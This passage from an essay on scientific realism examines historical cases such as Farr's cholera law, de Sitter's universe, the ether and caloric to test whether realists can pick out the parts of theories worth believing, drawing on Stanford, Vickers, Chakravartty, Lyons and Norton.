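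The figures in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Farr derived both his formula and the number 12.8 from data on the deaths the formula describes. The theory predicted only that there would be fewer deaths higher up. A better test came from Liverpool, where the medical officer William Duncan reported that cholera deaths also followed Farr's law.

It also seems possible to weaken the three claims. We can predict Smith's result by supposing only that filth somehow causes disease and also makes the air dirty, and Farr's by supposing only that people on low ground are exposed to more of whatever causes cholera. Eyler suggests that their water supply explains this exposure. In Farr's own figures, the districts with the most cholera were both the lowest and the ones that drew their water from furthest down the Thames, after more sewage had entered it. The physician John Snow had already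 argued that people caught cholera by swallowing contaminated water, but in 1852 Farr still regarded such water mainly as another source of bad air.

Deployment realists can probably answer Tulodziecki, and the weaker claims are true. But those claims are mostly about observable things like filth, water and hills, and the only unobservable left is an unspecified cause of cholera. Farr's law doesn't help structural realists much either, since germ theory doesn't relate cholera to height above a river.

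The idea of fermentation raises a different problem. Tulodziecki grants that the predictions did not depend on it. But it explained why some diseases were worse in hot weather, why people caught some only once and why epidemics ended. Peters thinks we should believe a claim that accounts for more facts than scientists used to construct it, so he might have to accept that fermentation occurred in the blood. He could reply that the explanations were too loose to count.

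In *Abandoning the Realism Debate*, Tulodziecki doubts whether there was a well-defined zymotic theory. If there wasn't, deployment realists have no agreed derivation to examine and no clear working part to identify. That makes their method hard to apply to much of medicine. It also makes the theory's successes less of a threat to realism, because a vaguer theory is easier to fit to whatever happens.

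### Idealised suns and incompatible nuclei

Lyons argues that physicists often derive successful predictions from idealisations that are plainly false. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild solved Einstein's equations for a Sun that is perfectly round, never changes, does not rotate and is alone in the universe. Physicists used his solution to predict how the Sun bends starlight. The real Sun meets none of these conditions, but a deployment realist can easily answer with the weaker, true claim that the Sun is close enough to Schwarzschild's description. The Sun is nearly round and rotates slowly, and physicists can calculate that its flattening has a tiny effect on these predictions.

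Lyons's example from cosmology is harder. In 1917 Willem de Sitter described a universe that contains no matter and does not change. He predicted that light from very distant objects would look redder, because in such a universe atoms seem to vibrate more slowly the further away they are. In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that more distant galaxies look redder, and suggested that this might be de Sitter's effect. Astronomers now attribute the reddening to the expansion of space.

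De Sitter's universe is too empty to approximately describe ours, but structural realists have a good reply. The geometry he found also describes an expanding space in different coordinates, and by 1932 de Sitter himself was calling it an empty, expanding universe. He had found a real solution of Einstein's equations but misunderstood what it described. His prediction was also rather vague, since it required only that distant objects look redder.

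The philosopher Florian Boge has raised a related problem about models of the atomic nucleus. In the liquid-drop model, protons and neutrons interact strongly with their neighbours, like molecules in a drop of water. This model helped Bohr work out in 1939 that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. In the shell model, each particle moves almost independently, which explains why nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are unusually stable. These assumptions conflict, so at least one is false. If both are essential to risky novel predictions, that would refute Alai's claim that a hypothesis essential to such a prediction must be completely true.

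The realist's best answer is that neither success depends on every part of the picture behind it. The forces between the particles are strong, but most collisions can't happen because the states the particles would move into are already full. So a nucleus can hold together like a drop even though its particles move fairly freely. This removes much of the contradiction, but it also means physicists successfully used two pictures that can't both be literally true.

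### Success over a rival

David Harker thinks realists should look at how a theory improves on its rivals. On his view, a theory makes progress if it predicts something a rival can't explain, and we should believe the parts responsible for the difference. For example, Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom explained why a few alpha particles bounce back from gold foil, which earlier models couldn't explain. The small, heavy nucleus was responsible for this success, so we should believe in the nucleus, but not in the evenly spread negative charge that Rutherford put around it. The prediction doesn't have to be novel, and Rutherford's wasn't, since he used the results to construct his model.

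Harker admits that Priestley's success with inflammable air is a counterexample, because it favoured phlogiston over oxygen for a few years, and he challenges critics to find more. In *Comparative success and empirical progress without approximate truth*, Hricko finds four among the cases that Greg Frost-Arnold collected in 2019. Frost-Arnold was interested in misleading evidence, which supports a false theory over a better one that scientists had already considered. He argues that if past scientists often had such evidence, we probably do too.

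- Ancient astronomers saw no yearly shift in the positions of the stars, as they would have expected if the Earth went round the Sun.
- Needham and his colleague the Comte de Buffon saw tiny moving particles in boiled gravy, which they took for living things. Their microscopes were better than Spallanzani's, and probably showed them bacteria jostled by water molecules.
- Heat crosses empty space, which is easier to understand if heat is a substance than if it is the motion of particles.
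- Geologists in the early twentieth century had more evidence for fixed continents than for Wegener's moving ones.

Hricko's cases are not equally strong. Physicists who thought heat was a kind of motion could say, and many did, that it crosses space as waves. Hricko also doesn't name anything that the theory of fixed continents predicted and the theory of moving continents could not explain. He concludes that the cases give us a strong but not decisive reason to doubt Harker's view, because neither he nor Harker has examined more than a handful of cases.

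None of the four involves a novel prediction, so they don't affect deployment realists who insist on one. For Harker, the missing shift of the stars is the most serious. The shift exists, but the first one Friedrich Bessel measured, in 1838, was about a third of a second of arc, nearly 200 times too small to see with the naked eye. Ptolemy's theory correctly implied that nobody would see it, because the theory claimed that the Earth does not move. Harker's rule would have given people a reason to believe that claim for well over a thousand years.

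## Can the parts worth believing be picked out before a theory is replaced?

Selective realists would like to know which parts of present theories to believe before those theories are replaced. Fresnel's calculation of the bright spot, for example, did not need the ether, but knowing that would have been more useful in 1850, when physicists believed in the ether, than it is today. Stanford argues that selective realists can't tell in advance which parts to believe. He objects to how philosophers judge old theories and to how scientists have judged their own.

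### Judging with hindsight

A defender of selective realism has to decide which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful. Kyle Stanford, in a 2006 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that realists answer both questions by checking which parts survive in present theories. The two answers are then bound to agree, so their agreement is no evidence that success comes from truth.

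Psillos replies that how a theory made its successful predictions doesn't depend on what later replaced it, so we can study this before asking what its successor kept. His example is the orbit of Mercury. Relative to the stars, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 574 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers using Newton's theory could account for 531 of these by adding up the pulls of the other planets. Einstein explained the remaining 43 in 1915. He took it for granted that Newton's law of attraction and the pulls of the planets accounted for the 531, and he insisted that his own theory should yield Newton's law as a limiting case. So he knew what had made Newton's theory successful before he had a successor to compare it with.

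The example shows that a scientist can make such a judgement without hindsight, but it is a fairly easy case. Einstein credited the success to the planets' gravitational effects on one another. An astronomer in 1880 would have credited it more specifically to a force between the planets, and general relativity has no such force.

Norton (2026), in *The Proliferation of Scientific Realisms*, gives an example in which the credit did change. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley discovered that the stars shift slightly during the year because the Earth is moving, much as vertical rain seems to slant towards someone who is walking. If starlight comes straight down at speed c and the Earth moves sideways at speed v, the Newtonian rule for adding velocities gives the angle of the slant, θ, as

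tan θ = v/c

The Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the angle is about 20 seconds of arc, as Bradley found. Norton thinks Bradley could very plausibly have credited this success to the Newtonian rule. According to relativity, the rule is false, and the prediction succeeded only because the rule gets the direction of the light nearly right. The rule implies that the light reaches us slightly faster than c, whereas in relativity it arrives at exactly c. The relativistic formula is sin θ = v/c, which changes the angle by about a ten-millionth of a second of arc.

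Norton is right that scientists often revise such judgements, but Bradley could have made this revision himself, without knowing relativity. He had measured only a direction, so his success was no evidence for what the rule implies about speed. He had no reason to doubt that part of the rule, but he could have seen that his observations did not support it.

The agreement that Stanford describes is also not as automatic as he suggests. Realists know what modern physics says about electrons in metals, yet still can't find much truth behind Drude's number. Psillos and Norton accept the same modern thermodynamics but disagree about what Carnot needed, which would be hard to explain if present theory settled what had made a past theory successful. Norton argues that Carnot could not have set up his analysis without the false claim that heat is conserved. Carnot thought an engine had to pass heat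 to a colder body because the heat had to go somewhere. If heat can turn into work, the natural guess is that 100 joules of heat could do 100 joules of work. When William Thomson gave up the conservation of heat, he had to add a separate principle to rule this out.

Stanford's objection does apply to some realist writing. Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, defends Psillos's criterion for working posits against the charge that it requires hindsight. The criterion does not mention truth, and we can apply it at any date if an "available" alternative means one available when the scientist made the prediction. But Lyons finds that Psillos reasons differently in his study of the ether. Psillos points out that physicists kept the general equations for the motion of light waves and abandoned the mechanical models of the ether, and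 he seems to conclude from this alone that the equations were essential and the models were not. Realists can avoid this reasoning, which is the kind Stanford objects to, by examining the derivation, as they can with the bright spot.

### Maxwell, Weismann and Lavoisier

Psillos thinks picking out the essential parts of a theory is not very difficult, because "eminent scientists do the required identification all the time". Stanford replies with examples of three eminent scientists who misidentified those parts.

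Maxwell ended his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) by arguing that there must be a medium between bodies that exchange energy. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. During that time its energy is in neither the Sun nor the Earth, so Maxwell thought it had to be in some substance between them. Quoting the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli, he wrote that energy "cannot be contained in any vessel except the inmost substance of material things". Physicists now think the electromagnetic field carries the energy and needs no material to support it. Stanford acknowledges that scholars disagree about how Maxwell conceived of the field, but he thinks this passage is explicit enough about the need for a medium.

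Weismann argued in 1892 that hereditary material controls what a cell becomes. The cells of an organism have very different properties, so he concluded that each kind of cell must receive a different part of the material. He did not consider that every cell might carry the same material and use different parts.

Lavoisier wrote in 1785 that one can hardly think about the phenomena of heat without accepting that a special fluid gets between the particles of bodies and separates them. He wrote much the same in his later textbook.

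Stanford argues from these cases that scientists have repeatedly misjudged which parts of their theories were necessary for success, so we are probably misjudging ours. This new pessimistic induction is in one respect harder to answer than Laudan's, because it would stand even if a realist showed that every successful past theory owed its success to true claims. It concerns our ability to recognise those claims while a theory is still in use. Without that ability, selective realists can't say which parts of present theories to trust. Stanford therefore asks them for a "prospectively applicable" criterion, which scientists could have applied to past theories at the time and can apply to present ones.

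The three cases are not equally good evidence. Lavoisier was more cautious than the quotation suggests. In the same textbook he added that, strictly speaking, we need not suppose that caloric is a real substance, and that it is enough to think of it as whatever cause pushes the particles of matter apart. That is close to the weaker claim a deployment realist would recommend.

Weismann's mistake does not seem to have produced a novel prediction. He predicted that the material in sex cells would be halved because the amount would otherwise double in every generation, and this reasoning does not depend on how the body's other cells share the material out. Biologists in 1892 also had evidence against him, since Hans Driesch had recently separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a complete larva. A realist who believed only what novel predictions required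 would have accepted the halving and suspended judgement about the rest.

Maxwell is Stanford's best case, because his theory made impressive novel predictions and he was explicit about what he thought it required. But Maxwell had already calculated the speed of light without his mechanical model, and he did not claim that the calculation used the properties of a material. He argued instead that energy could not exist without a material to hold it, which is an argument about what would make the theory intelligible. A realist in 1873 could have accepted the equations and disagreed with Maxwell about the need for a material, since his predictions did not test that claim.

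Three cases are also a small sample, and Stanford chose them because the scientists were wrong. Bradley, Einstein and many others may have judged correctly. But the realist wants to rely on such judgements, and so needs some evidence that such judgements are usually right.

Each of the three scientists could think of only one thing that would do the job, and concluded that it must exist. Stanford suggests that the lesson of history is about beliefs that people reach by eliminating the alternatives, whether or not the things concerned are observable. This is plausible, since nobody can eliminate an alternative that nobody has thought of. It also gives the selective realist a reason, before a theory is replaced, to be wary of any claim whose main support is that nothing else seems possible.

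### Working out what not to believe

Vickers argues that realists can answer historical counterexamples without saying which claims deserve belief. He also thinks they can do something useful with present theories, because claims that a success does not support are easier to identify than claims that it does. He goes through a derivation and checks each assumption to see whether a weaker claim would work in its place.

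Bohr could have done this in 1913 and noticed that his predictions about ionised helium needed the electron's energies but not its orbits. Vickers thinks Bohr might even have predicted, correctly, that the next theory would have no orbits. Something similar did happen before the old theory had a successor. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg set out to build a new mechanics without the electron's orbit, partly because nobody could observe it.

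Bohr may have found it inconceivable for an electron to have a definite energy without following a definite path. Vickers replies that Bohr could still have separated his two reasons for belief. The predictions supported the energies, and he believed in the orbits because the energies seemed to require them. Vickers uses this to answer Stanford's question of why scientists ever believed more than their successes depended on. His answer is that the extra claims seemed to follow from the ones that had succeeded. This explanation fits Maxwell's argument about energy very well.

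Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen is a problem for Vickers's method because nobody in 1916 could have replaced his turning orbits with the abstract structure that his theory shares with Dirac's. A physicist using the method might therefore have kept the orbits. So the method can give us reason to doubt some false claims, but the claims it leaves may still be false.

It also doesn't give Stanford what he asked for, because we can't learn what to believe from a list of claims to doubt, however long. Stanford makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, who argued that novel success shows a theory to be partly true but declined to say how much of it is true, or in what respects. Stanford points out that nearly every theory is partly true. Creationists, for example, divide organisms into almost the same species as modern biologists do. Vickers is in a somewhat better position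 than Leplin, because he can name particular claims that a success doesn't support, but he needs something else to establish what we should believe.

### Properties that instruments detect

Anjan Chakravartty does specify what to believe in his version of selective realism, which he calls semirealism. In *Realism in the Desert and in the Jungle*, Chakravartty (2012) describes it as an attempt to combine the most promising refinements of realism into the most defensible position possible. He distinguishes a thing's detection properties, the causal properties through which it affects our instruments, from its auxiliary properties, which are any others that a theory attributes to it. Auxiliary properties may be real, but we have no good reason to think so until we detect them.

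J. J. Thomson's experiments on cathode rays in 1897 are a good illustration. Thomson sent the rays through an electric field of strength E and a magnetic field of strength B, which pushed them in opposite directions. A particle with charge e and speed v feels an electric force eE and a magnetic force evB. When these balance, the beam goes straight and

v = E/B

Thomson could then calculate e/m, the ratio of the particle's charge to its mass, from how far one of the fields alone bent the beam. He found this ratio to be about a thousand times larger than for a charged hydrogen atom. His apparatus responded to the charge and the mass, so they are detection properties, and physicists still attribute them to electrons. Thomson also thought of the electron as a tiny classical body with an exact position at every moment. Nothing in the apparatus responded to such a position, and most physicists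 later gave up the idea.

The distinction works well on two of Stanford's three cases. No instrument in 1873 responded to the density or stiffness of the ether, so a physicist at the time could have recognised these as auxiliary properties. Similarly, no one had detected a difference between the hereditary materials of different cells. Under the microscope, dividing cells seemed to share the material equally.

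Caloric is a harder case. A thermometer works because mercury expands when it gets warmer, and caloric theorists thought that repulsion between particles of caloric pushed the mercury apart. On their account, the thermometer responded to this repulsion, so the repulsion would be a detection property. Chakravartty can reply that we should give the minimal description that accounts for the detection, which here is only that something makes mercury expand. This seems right, but it is much the same as looking for the weakest sufficient claim. A scientist convinced that only a fluid could expand mercury will think that the minimal description includes a fluid.

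Semirealism draws partly on the work of Ian Hacking, who argued in the 1980s that we should believe in electrons because experimenters use them as tools to investigate other things. Norton objects that Hacking mostly describes how convinced the experimenters are, rather than giving evidence. Physicists become just as convinced of special relativity when its two postulates keep yielding correct results. If repeated successful use is a good reason for belief, it supports theories as well as entities. Norton seems right, though Hacking's argument can be improved. An experimenter who can turn a cause up and down and see the effect change has ruled out many other explanations, and that is evidence. But experimenters can do this with heat as easily as with electrons, and it would not have shown Lavoisier that heat was not a fluid.

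### Claims that nearly every scientist accepts

In his 2023 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers looked for scientific claims that we can expect to last forever. His criterion, as Norton reports it, is that at least 95% of a large scientific community with diverse perspectives accepts the claim as an established scientific fact. He used this criterion instead of analysing derivations. Vickers thinks we can be as sure of claims that meet it as we are that the Hiroshima bomb fell on 6 August 1945.

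This relies on scientists' judgement, which Stanford has given us reason to distrust. But his cases concern what individuals thought their theories required, whereas this is a whole community's judgement about what the evidence has established. Weismann's claim that cells receive different hereditary materials would not have passed, because other biologists disputed it from the start. Caloric probably wouldn't have passed either, since there were always physicists who thought heat was a kind of motion.

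The requirement of diversity is also useful. Most North American geologists in the 1940s rejected the idea that continents move, and a survey of them alone might have found close to 95% agreement. But Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain defended the idea, and it had considerable support in the southern hemisphere, so a worldwide survey would probably have fallen short of 95%.

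The ether is again the hardest case. By the 1880s very few physicists doubted that light waves had a medium. Vickers could say that their community was too small and too uniform to count, since even in 1900 there were only about a thousand academic physicists, most of them in Europe and North America. This is a fair point and resembles Fahrbach's argument that most scientific work is recent. But we would then have to judge how large a community needs to be, and we would be making that judgement with the ether in mind.

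Norton also thinks Vickers underestimates the chance of error. He further argues that only evidence can establish a claim, though he accepts that scientists' agreement is a strong sign of good evidence. Vickers can accept this second point, since non-specialists usually can't assess the evidence directly and can reasonably use agreement as a guide to it. But a chemist deciding whether to believe some part of chemistry gains little from learning that other chemists believe it.

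Norton compares Vickers's view with that of Carl Hoefer, who recommends belief in those parts of science that we can't conceive of being seriously wrong unless we resort to radical scepticism. Hoefer includes chemistry and leaves out quantum theory. Norton replies that what is inconceivable today may be conceivable tomorrow. Maxwell's argument supports him, since Maxwell could not conceive of energy without a material to hold it. But chemists have many independent reasons to believe that water contains hydrogen and oxygen, and would still have the others if one failed, whereas Maxwell's insistence on a material medium depended largely on a single assumption about energy.

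### Seeking truth without believing

Lyons concludes from the history that the attempts to justify belief in theories have failed. He still calls himself a realist, because he holds that science aims at the truth about things we can't observe. He names this position Socratic scientific realism, after Socrates, who sought knowledge without claiming to have it.

Lyons hypothesizes that scientists change their theories to get more of what he calls experientially concretized truth. A statement has this kind of truth if it is true and scientists have connected it by deduction to reports of particular observations, with no false statement blocking the connection.

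He uses this to explain some of the ways scientists choose between theories. Suppose that on one theory the planets always follow Kepler's laws, and on another they do so except in 2500, when Mars will move in a square. The two fit all past observations equally well, but no astronomer would take the second seriously. Realists often say that the first is more likely to be true because it is simpler, but have trouble explaining why simplicity should be a sign of truth. Lyons says that the exception about Mars, even if true, has no connection with any observation so far, so adding it can't increase the kind of truth that scientists seek. He argues that the same aim requires or encourages eleven virtues of theories, including accuracy, consistency and testability.

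Lyons also needs to explain why theories succeed if we have no reason to think they are even approximately true. His explanation, modest surrealism, is that the mechanisms a theory describes would, if they existed, produce the phenomena we have observed and some we have not observed yet. This applies to Kepler's sweeping force and to the ether as easily as to a true theory, but it comes close to restating the success. Fresnel's theory, for example, predicted a spot that nobody on the prize committee expected. Light waves really do reinforce and cancel one another, and this explains the successful prediction better than saying that an ether would have produced the spot.

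Socratic realism avoids Stanford's objections because it doesn't require anyone to pick out the true parts of a theory. Lyons says we can sometimes tell roughly where a theory falls short of the aim, but not which of its statements achieve it. For the same reason, Socratic realism doesn't help anyone decide what to believe. Norton complains about definitions of realism that refer to the aims of science, and remarks that "We all seek things that, alas, we never achieve." Lyons could reply that a doctor can treat a patient for a bacterial infection without believing in bacteria, if the treatment works. That is true, but van Fraassen could say the same, and most people who call themselves realists want to believe that the bacteria exist.

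### Should realists be selective at all?

Norton rejects both Lyons's retreat from belief and the attempt to select which parts of a theory to believe. He defends what he calls small-r realism, the view that our evidence gives us good reason to expect most of our mature, well-supported science to last, though there is always some chance of error. He thinks selective realists promise more certainty about the selected parts of a theory than any evidence could provide, and ignore the evidence for the other parts.

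The charge about certainty seems exaggerated. Norton admits that he may be reading too much into the lack of explicit disclaimers, and some selective realists do include them. Alai, for instance, says we can never be certain that a hypothesis was essential.

The charge about evidence is more serious. In 1897 Thomson had good evidence that cathode rays were charged particles, not the waves in the ether that some German physicists believed them to be. Structural realists would have told him to believe only the structure of his theory. Norton and Jonathan Bain found in 2001 that the structure that lasted through later theories of the electron was its Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for its energy, which nobody could have picked out in 1897. Norton thinks it would have been irrational for Thomson to disregard his evidence for particles in favour of a structure he couldn't identify.

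This is a good objection to structural realism as advice for working scientists. It is less effective against deployment realists, who would have let Thomson believe in charged particles if his results required them. Norton accepts that evidence can support some parts of a theory more than others, and that we can sometimes work out which, but he doubts that there is a general rule for doing so. Psillos's criterion needed extra clauses to exclude unsuitable alternatives, and Norton expects that any such rule will need more and more of them. The difficulties with Vickers's and Alai's versions suggest he may be right. If he is, chemists and biologists have to decide case by case what their evidence supports, using what they know about their subjects.

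Norton's own view also has a drawback. If physicists had followed it in the 1880s, they would have concluded that the ether almost certainly existed, since they regarded it as part of their best-supported science. Norton can call this one of the occasional errors that anyone who reasons from evidence must expect. But a selective realist could have avoided the error, without knowing anything about relativity, by checking what Fresnel's and Maxwell's calculations used.
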